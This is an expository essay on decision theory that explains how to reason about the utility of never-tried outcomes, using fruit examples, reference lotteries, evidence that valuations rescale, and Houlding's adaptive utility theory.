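# Uncertain Utility of Novel Outcomes That May Be Better or Worse Than Any Before

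## Choosing when an option has never been tried

Decision theory studies how a person should choose among options with uncertain results. Its standard form requires the probability of each possible result and the value of that result to the person choosing. Statisticians have developed many methods for estimating the probabilities, but the theory usually assumes that the person already knows the values. This assumption fails for anything the person has never experienced, and the failure matters most when the new thing may be far better or far worse than everything they have known.

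*Nonparametric Predictive Utility Inference*, a 2009 talk by Houlding and Coolen, uses fruit to introduce the problem. A person has eaten five kinds of fruit, which they value at 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two fruits they have never tasted, dragon fruit and mangosteen, then become available. Which fruit should they take if they will choose only once, and which should they take today if they will choose again tomorrow?

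### What the numbers mean

An outcome is what a choice leads to, described in as much detail as matters to the chooser. Here the outcomes are eating one fruit or another. If the person also cares about ripeness, eating a ripe mangosteen and eating an unripe one are different outcomes. Utility is a number representing how much an outcome is worth to the chooser. In his lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz warns against equating utility with pleasure or welfare, because it covers everything that moves a person, including duty and concern for others.

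Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a stallholder offers the person a sealed bag that is equally likely to hold the 0.7 fruit or the 0.3 fruit. The bag's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the person should be indifferent between the bag and the 0.5 fruit. If a mangosteen replaces the 0.3 fruit, the expected utility becomes 0.5 × 0.7 plus 0.5 times an unknown number, so the person can't calculate it.

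Analysts usually avoid the problem of untried options by fixing utilities in advance. For example, they assign 0.9 to an apple and 0.5 to a banana, or value money by a fixed logarithmic formula. Houlding and Coolen point out that this assumes the utility of an outcome will never surprise the chooser.

Utility numbers come from a procedure that sets the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. A reference lottery is a gamble between these two. The utility of a third outcome is the chance of the best outcome at which a person does not mind whether they play the gamble or get the third outcome for certain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then has utility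 0.75.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Every new number is four times the old one, plus one. Expected utilities change in the same way, so the options keep the same ranking. Temperature scales also work like this. Days of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are days of 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second is not twice as warm as the first. But the ratio between two gaps stays the same, so on both holiday scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

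John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's utility scale is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, provided the person's preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) gives a version with four conditions. The person can compare any two options. Their preferences do not form a cycle. If one option ranks between two others, some mixtures of those two are better than it and some are worse. Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

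When an outcome is novel, the hardest requirement to meet is that the person can compare any two options. Someone who has never eaten a mangosteen can hardly say which lottery they would value as much as eating one. If an interviewer pressed them for a figure, their answer would be a prediction of how much they would like the fruit, and it might be a poor one.

The lottery method can also measure outcomes that are better or worse than both of its reference points. Schwarz takes two ordinary outcomes, one worth 0 and one worth 1, and a new outcome that the person prefers to both. If the person is indifferent between the outcome worth 1 and an even gamble between the new outcome and the one worth 0, the new outcome must be worth 2. If the person is instead indifferent when the gamble gives only a 1 percent chance of the new outcome, the new outcome is worth 100. Similarly, if the person is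 indifferent between the outcome worth 0 and a gamble with a 99 percent chance of the outcome worth 1 and a 1 percent chance of something terrible, the terrible outcome has utility −99.

So 0 and 1 are the ends of the utility scale only when they are assigned to the worst and best outcomes there are. Schwarz notes that philosophers disagree about whether utility has any upper or lower limit.

### Rank and size

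A ranking of outcomes carries much less information than their utilities. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists argued that people's choices could reveal only how they rank outcomes. If they had been right, expected utility would have been meaningless, because an average of ranks depends on the arbitrary numbers used to label them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even gamble between outcomes labelled 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even gamble between outcomes labelled 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

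The same is true of the fruits. Changing the favourite's utility from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.95 does not change the order of the five. But the sealed bag's utility falls to 0.45 in the first case and rises to 0.625 in the second, so the person should refuse to swap the 0.5 fruit for the bag in the first case and agree to in the second.

The difference is even sharper for the mangosteen. Suppose a friend with excellent judgement promises that the person will like a good mangosteen better than any of the five. The rank of a good mangosteen is then certain, but its utility could still be 0.71 or 0.99. Suppose one in four mangosteens on the stall is rotten, and a rotten one is worth 0.2. Buying a mangosteen then has an expected utility of about 0.58 if a good one is worth 0.71, and about 0.79 if it is worth 0.99. The familiar favourite is worth 0.7, which is between the two, so the friend's promise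 isn't enough to decide what to buy, even though it is true.

### Not knowing what will happen, and not knowing what it is worth

The risk of getting a rotten mangosteen is an ordinary one that probability theory handles well. The person does not know which fruit they will get. Their doubt about the taste of a good mangosteen is different, because they could know exactly which fruit they were holding and still not know how much they would like it.

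Houlding separates the two kinds of uncertainty with an example of two cake shops. A customer can visit only one and must buy whatever it has. One shop always sells chocolate cake. The other sells carrot cake on some days and sponge on others. The customer may be unsure which cake the second shop has today, which is a fact about the shop, and whether they would like carrot better than sponge, which is a fact about them. The two can be connected even though the customer's taste doesn't determine which cake is on sale. If the owner is good at guessing what the day's customers prefer, then evidence that this customer would prefer carrot is also some evidence that carrot is on sale.

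Describing outcomes more finely, so that "eating a mangosteen and loving it" and "eating a mangosteen and hating it" count as separate outcomes, may turn doubt about an outcome's worth into doubt about which outcome will occur. Schwarz's account supports this approach, since it requires an outcome to settle everything the chooser cares about. But the person still has to judge how good or bad the taste could be and how probable each degree is, and five familiar fruits may be poor evidence for either.

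Simon (1955) described this lack of knowledge in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, writing of a choosing organism that "it doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese." He then turned to ordinary uncertainty, where an organism may also choose an alternative to find out its consequences. In both cases, he added, the information is part of the pay-off. This is why it matters whether the person in the fruit example chooses once or many times. By eating a first mangosteen, even a disappointing one, they learn whether to buy a second.

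Simon gave the cheese example as a case where experience may *change* the pay-off function, which doesn't distinguish discovering a taste one already had from acquiring a new one. Houlding, who cites the remark, considers only discovery. In his view, a person's true preferences stay fixed while their beliefs about them change. Adaptive utility theory, which treats the utility function as unknown and updates beliefs about it from experience, rests on that view.

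Houlding also draws on everyday commerce. Buyers test-drive cars, and companies hand out free samples and sell new products at a trial price. He argues that these practices would be pointless if customers knew exactly how much they would like the product. The test drive is the weaker example, because a driver may only be checking the car's brakes and gearbox. A free sample of cheese supports his argument better, because the label already lists the ingredients and the shopper mostly learns how much they like the cheese.

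### What the old fruits have to do with the new one

The person can learn about the mangosteen from the other five fruits only by assuming some connection between them. Houlding and Coolen assume that the utilities are exchangeable, which means that the order in which they arrive carries no information about their values.

Suppose someone draws two apples and one pear from a bag, one at a time and without looking. The pear is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the draws are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because once an apple has come out, the chance that the next fruit is the pear rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Earlier exchangeable draws can therefore help predict later ones, even though there is no reason in advance to expect one position in the sequence to differ from another.

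For the mangosteen, exchangeability means that, before tasting anything, the person had no more reason to expect a high or a low utility from the sixth fruit than from the first. This can easily be false, because people often try the most appealing things first, and later ones then tend to disappoint. Even when the assumption holds, it doesn't limit how far the sixth utility can be from the other five. Six utilities between 0.3 and 0.7 can be exchangeable, and so can six that include a −50, as long as the −50 was equally likely to turn up at any point.

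The person in the example at least knows what they are being asked about. Dragon fruit and mangosteen have names and a known appearance, and so does Vegemite, the case in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), a blog post on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite can still consider a bet with three jars of it as the stake and list "eating Vegemite" among the possible outcomes, but they don't know the utility of eating it.

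A person who lived before anyone had found the mangosteen could not have listed it as a possibility. Theorists call this unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, trace it to causes ranging from missing concepts to absent-mindedness. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, models a chooser who cannot name the new thing but can still assign a probability to something new appearing.

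### The question left open in 2009

Nonparametric predictive utility inference (NPUI) predicts a new outcome's utility only from its possible rank among the known ones. Houlding and Coolen presented it at the Progic workshop in 2009, and Houlding and Coolen (2012) later offered it as a possible strategy for cases where prior information is extremely vague.

The last question Houlding and Coolen asked in the talk was how to set the scale within the interval from 0 to 1. More generally, they asked how to reason from past cases to a new one that may be far better or far worse than anything observed, when its actual value matters and not just its rank.

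The choice can depend on whether utility has an upper limit. Suppose the person thinks there are nine chances in ten that a mangosteen is worth 0.4, and one in ten that it is better than all five known fruits. If no outcome can be worth more than 1, the mangosteen's expected utility is at most 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46, well below the favourite's 0.7. Without that limit, the mangosteen has the higher expected utility if the good case is worth more than 3.4.

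The worst possible outcome matters as much as the best. Suppose the mangosteen has a 99 percent chance of being worth 0.9, better than any fruit so far, and a 1 percent chance of being bad. The person should still refuse it if the bad case is worth less than about −19. Having tried only five fruits, worth between 0.3 and 0.7, the person has little evidence about whether values like 3.4 or −19 are possible, let alone how likely they are.

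Defining the scale to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help either. If the best possible outcome turns out to be worth 3.4 in the old units, the person can relabel it as 1 and leave 0 where it was, but the 0.7 fruit then drops to about 0.21 and the other four shrink in proportion. This keeps the order of the five fruits and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but changes their positions between the worst and the best outcomes. The person could not have known those positions while the best was still a guess.

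## Why past outcomes should not set the limits of utility

A person could build a utility scale from the five familiar fruits alone, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1. The fruits previously at 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5 would then move to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Restricting the mangosteen's utility to the range between 0 and 1 would mean assuming that no outcome can be better than the best experienced so far or worse than the worst.

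### Turning the lottery round

Suppose the person finally eats a mangosteen and prefers it to all five fruits. As in Schwarz's examples, they can measure it by turning the lottery round and making the new outcome the prize. If they are indifferent between the old favourite for certain and a gamble with a 25 percent chance of a mangosteen and a 75 percent chance of the worst known fruit, then

1 = 0.25 × u + 0.75 × 0,

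where u is the mangosteen's utility, so u is 4. In general, the new utility is 1 divided by the probability. A mangosteen that is only slightly better than the favourite would need a probability of about 95 percent, which gives it a utility of about 1.05.

The same method works for an outcome worse than any before. Suppose the person bites into an unripe persimmon and finds it worse than any of the five fruits. If they are indifferent between the worst known fruit and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of the old favourite and a 25 percent chance of the persimmon, then 0 = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × v, so the persimmon's utility v is −3.

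Adding 3 to every number and dividing by 7 would make the scale run from 0 to 1 again. The persimmon would then be at 0 and the mangosteen at 1. The five fruits the person already knew would lie between 0.43 and 0.57, taking up one seventh of the new scale.

As with the two holiday scales, the new numbers do not change how the person chooses among the old fruits. On the original scale, a bag with a 30 percent chance of the favourite and a 70 percent chance of the worst old fruit was worth 0.3, slightly more than the fruit worth 0.25. On the stretched scale, the bag is worth 0.471 and the fruit 0.464, so the person should still take the bag.

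Recording the mangosteen as a 1 on the old scale, by contrast, changes which gambles the person would take. A 40 percent chance of a mangosteen, with the worst old fruit otherwise, has an expected utility of 1.6. The cap lowers this to 0.4, so the person would turn the gamble down for their favourite fruit, or even for the fruit worth 0.5. Using the cap therefore means assuming that the person would never risk their favourite for anything they have not yet tried, which is a strong claim about their preferences.

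The reversed lottery shows that a utility of 4 makes sense. It gives no reason to expect one before the first bite.

### Every favourite was once new

Houlding remarks that every experience a person has had, including their favourite, must once have been new to them. If the person first ate the five fruits in an order that gave utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.125, 1 and 0.25, a cap at the best utility so far would have been wrong at the second and fourth fruits. Houlding also points to people who order meals they have never tasted, and to patients with severe medical problems who accept a treatment for a faint chance of a life unlike any they have known. A cap would make the patients' choice hard to explain.

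This argument proves less than it seems to. A rule that failed twice may hold from now on, and everybody has a best experience that nothing later in their life surpasses. The argument's strength depends on how likely the next new thing is to beat the record.

If the five known utilities and the new one are exchangeable and there are no ties, each of the six is equally likely to be the best, so the new one has a 1 in 6 chance of being the best. It has the same chance of being the worst, so a sixth fruit has a 1 in 3 chance of falling outside the range of the first five. With n known outcomes, the chance of a new best is 1 in n+1, as is the chance of a new worst. Houlding and Coolen use these chances in their fruit example, but they assume a scale with fixed ends at 0 and 1, so a new best can lie only between the favourite and 1.

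The chance that the next outcome sets a new record falls as experience grows, but these chances add up over many trials. Among 200 exchangeable outcomes, the best is as likely to be in the second hundred as in the first. Someone who has tried a hundred foods therefore has an even chance of finding a new favourite among the next hundred.

Houlding tentatively suggests that people may become less willing to try new things as they gain experience. Under the 1 in n+1 rule, doubling the number of things tried roughly halves the chance that the next one is a new best, which could explain that pattern without any change in temperament.

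This figure describes only what the person should expect before learning any of the utilities. Once they know the five values, exchangeability alone no longer guarantees the 1 in 6. Keeping it requires a further assumption, which Houlding and Coolen borrow from the statistician Bruce Hill. The chance of a new best could fall to zero, but only if the person already knew the upper limit, for example that no fruit could be worth more than 1, and their favourite had reached it.

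### Giving a new best no chance at all

Capping utility at the best past outcome gives probability zero to every higher utility. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies the earlier probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because zero multiplied by any number is zero, no evidence can raise the probability of a possibility that starts at zero.

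Suppose a friend who is right nine times out of ten about the person's tastes says that the mangosteen will be a new favourite. If the person had given this a probability of 1 in 6, it rises to 64 percent. If the person had given it 1 in 1,000, it rises to just under 1 percent, but four more equally reliable friends who independently agreed would raise it to 98 percent. If the person had given it zero, even a thousand such friends would not raise it. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule.

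If the person eats the mangosteen and finds it better than the cap allows, they would be right to drop the cap. But Bayes' rule can't describe that change of mind, because they gave this outcome zero probability and the formula would require them to divide by zero.

A more technical reply is that some zero probabilities are unavoidable. If utility is continuous, a person can hardly give a positive probability to every exact value, such as 1.37. But they can give positive probabilities to ranges of values, and the problem with the cap is that it gives zero probability to the whole range above 1.

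The main difficulty with this argument is that it may count against any ceiling on utility, including one far above past outcomes. A ceiling at 1,000 rules out 1,001 just as firmly as a ceiling at 1 rules out 2. Anyone who believes in a ceiling therefore has to hold that it follows from the nature of utility and is not an estimate that evidence might overturn. The best-known arguments for such a ceiling rely on gambles that would otherwise have infinite expected utility. These arguments support a ceiling somewhere, but not specifically at the utility of the best fruit a person has eaten.

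### A limit somewhere

This also answers a common defence of the cap, which is that people have finite brains and finite lives, so some outcome must be the best possible, and a scale from 0 to 1 merely acknowledges this. Even if the premise is true, it implies only that utility has an upper limit, while the cap also assumes that this person has already reached it. Human height presumably has a limit too, but the tallest person in a village is unlikely to be at it.

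A ceiling on utility still allows an endless series of new best outcomes. If the ceiling is 10, successive bests could be worth 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, each halfway between the previous one and the ceiling, so none reaches it.

The height of the upper bound on utility also affects how much risk a person should accept. Houlding notes that if utility has an upper bound, a person must become risk averse beyond some level of reward, because there is less and less left to gain. This may hardly affect everyday choices if the bound is far above anything familiar, but if it is set at the current favourite, the person should refuse every gamble that puts the favourite at risk.

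Knowing that utility has a ceiling doesn't help much in choosing without knowing how high the ceiling is. A 1 in 6 chance of a new best adds at most 0.33 to the mangosteen's expected utility if the ceiling is 2, but as much as 167 if it is 1,000.

### What the cap hides from someone who could experiment

A cap is most harmful when the person will choose again. Suppose they eat one fruit a day for ten days and can always have their favourite, worth 1. A mangosteen has a 1 in 6 chance of being a new best, a 1 in 6 chance of being a new worst, and a 4 in 6 chance of being ordinary, worth 0.25. After trying one on the first day, they can keep eating mangosteens if they love them or go back to their favourite if they don't.

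With the cap and the floor in place, a new best counts as 1 and a new worst as 0. The first day is worth 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0 + 4/6 × 0.25, or about 0.33. Each of the other nine days is worth 1 whatever happens, so the total is 9.33. Ten days of the favourite are worth 10, so the person should never try a mangosteen.

If a new best were worth 4 and a new worst −3, the first day would still be worth 0.33, because the extra gain and loss cancel out. But each of the other nine days would be worth 1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 1 = 1.5, raising the total to 13.83. Even a new best worth 1.5 and a new worst worth −0.5 would bring the total to about 10.08, just enough to justify the experiment. The person can enjoy a good result nine more times but, as Houlding observes, can avoid a bad one in future.

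Under the cap, no mangosteen can be better than the favourite, so information about the mangosteen is worthless to the person, and lengthening the ten days to ten years would not change that. Someone who adopted the cap after their first fruit would have no reason to taste a second, and so would never find out that the cap was wrong.

Someone who will choose only once should still take the favourite in all these versions, because they will have no later days on which to benefit from a good discovery. It can also be as misleading to assume that nothing will be worse than the worst past outcome as to assume that nothing will be better than the best. If a new best is worth 4, trying the mangosteen over ten days becomes a mistake when a new worst would be below −26. That value would be absurd for a disappointing fruit but reasonable for a poisonous one, and a scale based on harmless fruit eaten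 in the past would not include it, however much the person had eaten.

### Feelings that adjust to the range

A more serious objection, from psychology and neuroscience, is that feelings may rescale to fit whatever a creature is used to, so that the best thing in its current experience always registers as a 1 and the worst as a 0. Limits set by past experience would then describe how valuation works.

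There is good evidence for some rescaling. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021), in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, gave three macaques thousands of choices between a guaranteed amount of blackcurrant juice and a 50-50 gamble between two amounts. They kept the range of amounts constant for weeks and then changed it. Monkey A had 22 days with amounts from 0 to 0.5 millilitres, then 31 days from 0 to 1, then 17 days from 0.5 to 1. Monkey B had the same three ranges in a different order. Monkey C had two weeks with amounts from 0.1 to 1.3 millilitres, then 54 weeks with nothing above 0.5 before the researchers measured its preferences again.

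The researchers gave the smallest amount in each range a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. They found the certain amount that the animal valued as much as an even gamble between the two, gave that amount a utility of 0.5, and repeated this step to fill in the rest of the curve. They then scored how far the curve had adapted to a narrow range. A score of 0 meant the narrow-range curve was a piece of the wide-range curve, and a score of 1 meant the whole wide-range curve had shrunk to fit the narrow range.

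| Animal | Score in the low range | Score in the high range |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Monkey B | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Monkey C | 0.98 | not tested |

These scores come from only three animals, so they are a rough guide. Monkey C's high score after more than a year of small rewards fits the idea that old experience fades slowly.

The researchers assigned 0 and 1 to the ends of each range, so the monkey's choices could show only the shape of the curve between them, which reflects how willing the animal was to gamble. The scores therefore do not mean that half a millilitre was as good to a monkey in the low range as a whole millilitre was in the wide range.

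But a change in the curve's shape alters choices among familiar amounts, which the stretched fruit scale never does, so these results count against the assumption that the utilities of familiar outcomes stay fixed. They don't support a cap, because past extremes influenced the animals' later valuations without limiting them. Bujold and colleagues report that the curves of Monkeys A and B seemed to stretch immediately to include larger rewards when these appeared, while Monkey A's curve still reflected the small rewards many days after they disappeared. Brain recordings also point to incomplete rescaling. *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) reports that neurons encoding the value of goods on offer adapt only partly to the range.

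People rescale too, and it can lead them to choose badly. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) tested 800 participants in three phases. After some training, participants learned by trial and error which options gave the best outcomes, then chose among the same options outside their original context. Rescaling led to systematic errors in this last phase, and it was stronger when outcomes were less uncertain. Palminteri's laboratory, LNC2, explains rescaling as a shortcut in which people treat each result as a win or a loss. On this account, the shortcut makes decisions faster and better in the current task, which usually makes up for the mistakes when options later appear in other contexts.

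An experiment described by Bordeaux Neurocampus shows such a mistake. Rats and humans learned to choose within two fixed pairs of images, A or B and C or D. A was rewarded most often, followed by B, C and then D. When the researchers then offered B against C, both species preferred C, the better option in its original pair, although B had been rewarded more often.

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) measures the effect. In the study, 75 people learned about sets of options that gained them 1 or nothing and other sets that lost them 1 or nothing. They picked the better option 73 percent of the time while learning. They later chose between the worse options from the gain sets, which still gained 0.1 or 0.2 on average, and the better options from the loss sets, which lost 0.1 or 0.2 on average. They picked the options with an average gain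 only 40 percent of the time.

Rescaling may not be the whole explanation. In the same study, a model in which people get an inner reward for reaching a goal, on top of the payment, fitted the results equally well. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) offers another possible explanation, that people keep choosing what they have often chosen before. Whichever explanation is right, someone who picks C over B earns fewer rewards. The researchers can call that choice an error only because the rewards have a worth that the learned value does not reflect. Rescaled values work badly for comparing outcomes from different ranges, which a person must do when an outcome falls outside the range they know.

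### Whether rescaled feeling is utility

*Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) models why feelings would rescale. Every option has a true value between 0 and 1, but the chooser has a limited number of thresholds and can tell only which two the value lies between. Felt utility is the share of thresholds that the value passes. If two options lie between the same two thresholds, the chooser picks at random and is wrong half the time.

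The chooser makes the fewest mistakes when the thresholds divide past outcomes into equally common groups. With nine thresholds placed this way, it picks the worse of two random options 5 percent of the time. A simple rule can move the thresholds to these positions. Whenever an outcome falls between two thresholds, both move one small step closer together, so thresholds end up close together where outcomes are common.

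Suppose all values from 0 to 1 are equally common at first. The nine thresholds settle at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and an outcome with a true value of 0.85 exceeds eight of them. Then outcomes improve, and most are above 0.8. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, simulated such a change. In their example, the thresholds move up until an outcome of 0.85 exceeds only four. Average felt utility jumps from 0.5 to about 0.87 when the outcomes improve, then sinks back to 0.5, although the improvement is permanent. Psychologists call this return to an earlier level of happiness the hedonic treadmill.

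The outcome's true value has been 0.85 throughout, but the chooser can now tell good outcomes apart better. Before the move, the chooser had to guess between 0.84 and 0.88 because they lay in the same gap, and now a threshold separates them.

Robson and Robalino compare this to choosing the range on a voltmeter. If the range is too high, the needle hardly moves, and if it is too low, the needle jams against the stop. An engineer who sees the needle against the stop changes the range. Capping utility at the best past outcome is like concluding instead that the voltage equals the highest number on the dial. According to an abstract of *An Adapting Threshold Model of Utility*, by Robson and Whitehead, felt utility still adapts as the power to discriminate improves, but choice becomes fully optimal.

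In the basic model, true values always stay between 0 and 1, so it can't show what happens when an outcome is better than any before it. Robson and Robalino's version with steadily rising incomes comes closer. The whole range of outcomes keeps moving up, and the thresholds follow without ever fully catching up, so average felt utility settles at a constant level that is higher than if incomes had stood still.

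Survey evidence suggests that what people choose can differ from what they feel. In a 1998 study described by Robson and Robalino, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, but the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that someone who moved to Los Angeles because of that prediction might well be making a mistake. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue instead that the gap may be useful, with one kind of utility guiding the decision to move and another guiding choices after arrival.

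Their defence works better for evolution than for the student. In these models a good choice promotes biological fitness, but the student may care more about enjoying life in Los Angeles than about having descendants there. Felt happiness is also a flawed standard. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy* points out that people with serious chronic illnesses often adapt and report being very happy. If such a patient would still accept a dangerous operation for a good chance of a cure, the cure has a high utility for them, however happy they say they are.

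*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that the term "adaptation" covers many processes, including people's judgements, their ways of coping and the support they get from others. A patient who has learned to live well with an illness, for example, has done more than shift a few thresholds. It is therefore not safe to assume that all adaptation works like a monkey's response to juice.

The objection still raises a real worry that a wonderful mangosteen might spoil the other fruits. Suppose the person can have only one mangosteen, worth 4, and that eating it would reduce their enjoyment of the old favourite from 1 to 0.6 on each of the next nine days. The ten days would then be worth 4 + 9 × 0.6 = 9.4, less than the 10 from eating the favourite every day, so they should not eat the mangosteen. Eating it would still be worth four times as much as eating the favourite ever was. The loss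 occurs on the other nine days, and a person who describes the outcomes fully will count it there.

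## Learning an unknown utility function from experience

Someone who drops the cap still needs a way to reason about what a mangosteen might be worth. Adaptive utility theory treats the unknown utility like any other unknown quantity in statistics. The person lists its possible values, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced the theory in 1975, mainly for economic questions such as consumer demand. Cyert and DeGroot left its foundations largely unexamined, and Houlding later worked them out.

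### Utility with an unknown part

In this theory, the utility of an outcome r, written u(r | θ), depends on an unknown parameter θ. Although Houlding calls θ the person's state of mind, it represents their true preferences, which do not change and which they cannot choose.

Houlding and Coolen give the example of someone who cares about both saving and speed:

u(saving, speed | θ) = (1 − θ) × saving + θ × speed.

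Suppose this person is buying a car and thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. An economical car scores 0.8 for saving and 0.3 for speed, so it is worth 0.7 if θ is 0.2 and 0.4 if θ is 0.8. Its adaptive utility is the average of these, weighted by their probabilities:

adaptive utility of r = E[u(r | θ)] = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

A sports car that scores 0.2 for saving and 0.9 for speed also has an adaptive utility of 0.55. If the buyer test-drives the economical car and finds it worth only 0.4, they learn that θ is 0.8. The sports car must then be worth 0.76 to them, although they have never driven it.

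Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, suggested that a person might notice only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not its exact utility. That would be enough for the car buyer to learn θ, because 0.4 is below the expected 0.55 and 0.7 is above it. If θ had more possible values, a disappointing drive would rule out only some of them.

For a single choice, the person should act as if they were certain that each outcome was worth its average utility. Houlding accepts that the theory adds little in such cases. Its recommendations differ only when the person will choose again.

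### The value of a first taste

In Houlding's running example, a shopper has often eaten apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple has utility 0.5, and a banana has utility 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.1 with probability 0.6. The banana's expected utility is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so the shopper should take the apple if they will choose only once.

Now suppose they will choose on two days, and that they will know whether they like bananas after eating one. If they try a banana on the first day, they can eat another on the second day if they liked it, or go back to apples if they didn't. The expected utility of the second day is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

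| Plan | First day | Second day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on both days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Apple, then banana | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Banana on both days, whatever it tastes like | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Banana, then whichever fruit has proved better | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.08 |

The shopper should therefore try the banana first. Eating it gives 0.08 less expected utility on the first day than eating an apple, but knowing how it tastes adds 0.16 on the second. Houlding likewise splits the value of a choice into the expected worth of the outcome and the worth of what the person learns. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, compare such exploration to an investment whose return is information.

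Trying a banana is more worthwhile when there are more days of choices ahead. Here a banana is either 0.4 better than an apple or 0.4 worse, and the shopper should try one on the first day if the chance that it is better is more than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of days. The chance has to be above a half for one day and above a third for two, but about 9 percent is enough for ten. Houlding derives the same rule from slightly different numbers. Anyone who gives bananas any chance of being better should try one if the series of choices is long enough.

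Trying the banana is less attractive when its taste is less informative. If the shopper has a cold and judges the first banana correctly only four times in five, the second day is worth 0.58. The total for trying the banana then falls to 1.00, the same as for two apples. With a third day, trying it is worth at least 1.58, compared with 1.50 for three apples. This agrees with Houlding's remark that noisy evidence may justify an experiment only over a longer series of choices.

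### Information that arrives anyway

Over two days, the banana is the better first choice because the shopper can learn its worth only by eating it. Suppose instead that the shopper's twin, who has identical tastes, will eat a banana tonight and report back. The second day is then worth 0.66 whatever the shopper eats today. Starting with the banana still gives 1.08, but starting with the apple now gives 0.5 + 0.66 = 1.16. The twin's report makes the shopper better off but gives them no reason to eat a banana today.

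But Cyert and DeGroot wrote that even when the information does not depend on the first choice, the best first choice will differ from the one in traditional theory, because the person must allow for the ways their utilities may change. Houlding argues that this is a mistake. The shopper already expects a banana to be worth 0.42, and the average of the values they might expect tomorrow, weighted by today's probabilities, is also 0.42. Only information that depends on what they choose should affect the choice.

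Houlding's correction works for the fruit, but it requires that today's choice leave tomorrow's options and their worth unchanged, a condition he does not state. Suppose a shop sells a box of two apples at a discount, which makes the box worth 1.10, and the buyer must eat apples on both days. Without the twin, the box beats trying a banana, which is worth 1.08. If the twin's report is coming, the shopper should buy a single apple and wait, because that plan is worth 1.16. The report is the same whatever the shopper buys first, but it changes the best first choice because a shopper who bought the box could not use it. When today's choice does affect tomorrow's options or their worth, Cyert and DeGroot can be right.

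One of Houlding's examples combines learning with an irreversible choice. The owner of a machine that works only half the time does not know how much the stoppages will bother them. They can buy a perfect replacement at any of three dates, at a cost of 1.5 at the first, 1 at the second and 0.5 at the third. If they treat their present guess as the truth, they should replace the machine at once and lose 1.5. If they allow for learning, they should keep it for one period and replace it only if the stoppages bother them more than they expected, for an expected loss of about 1.4.

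Uncertainty about one's tastes also affects the value of information about the world. Suppose one of two closed boxes holds a mangosteen and the other a dragon fruit, and a person will love one fruit (worth 1) and hate the other (worth 0). If they know which fruit they love, labels on the boxes raise their expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If they think each fruit is equally likely to be the one they love, the labels don't raise it at all. Houlding shows that being surer of one's tastes does not always make such information more valuable. Someone who becomes surer that they would like both fruits equally has less use for the labels.

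### What Houlding's theorem proves

The case for maximising the average over states of mind rests on a theorem in Houlding's thesis. The theorem assumes the four conditions on preferences described earlier and two more from the statistician Frank Anscombe and the economist Robert Aumann. The first is that if two gambles differ only in the prize they give when one particular event happens, the person prefers the gamble with the better prize in that event. The second is that when a prize depends on both a lottery and an ordinary event, such as a horse race, the person does not care which comes first.

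The argument also assumes finite lists of outcomes and states of mind, with a probability for each state of mind. The person's tastes must carry no information about what will happen, unlike in the case of the cake shop whose owner guesses customers' preferences. The possible utility functions must also be commensurable, meaning that the person has scaled them so that their numbers can be compared. Under these assumptions, the theorem establishes that a person who meets the six conditions ranks choices by adaptive utility, and that the adaptive utility of a gamble is the average of the adaptive utilities of its prizes. Adaptive utility is the only function with both properties, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

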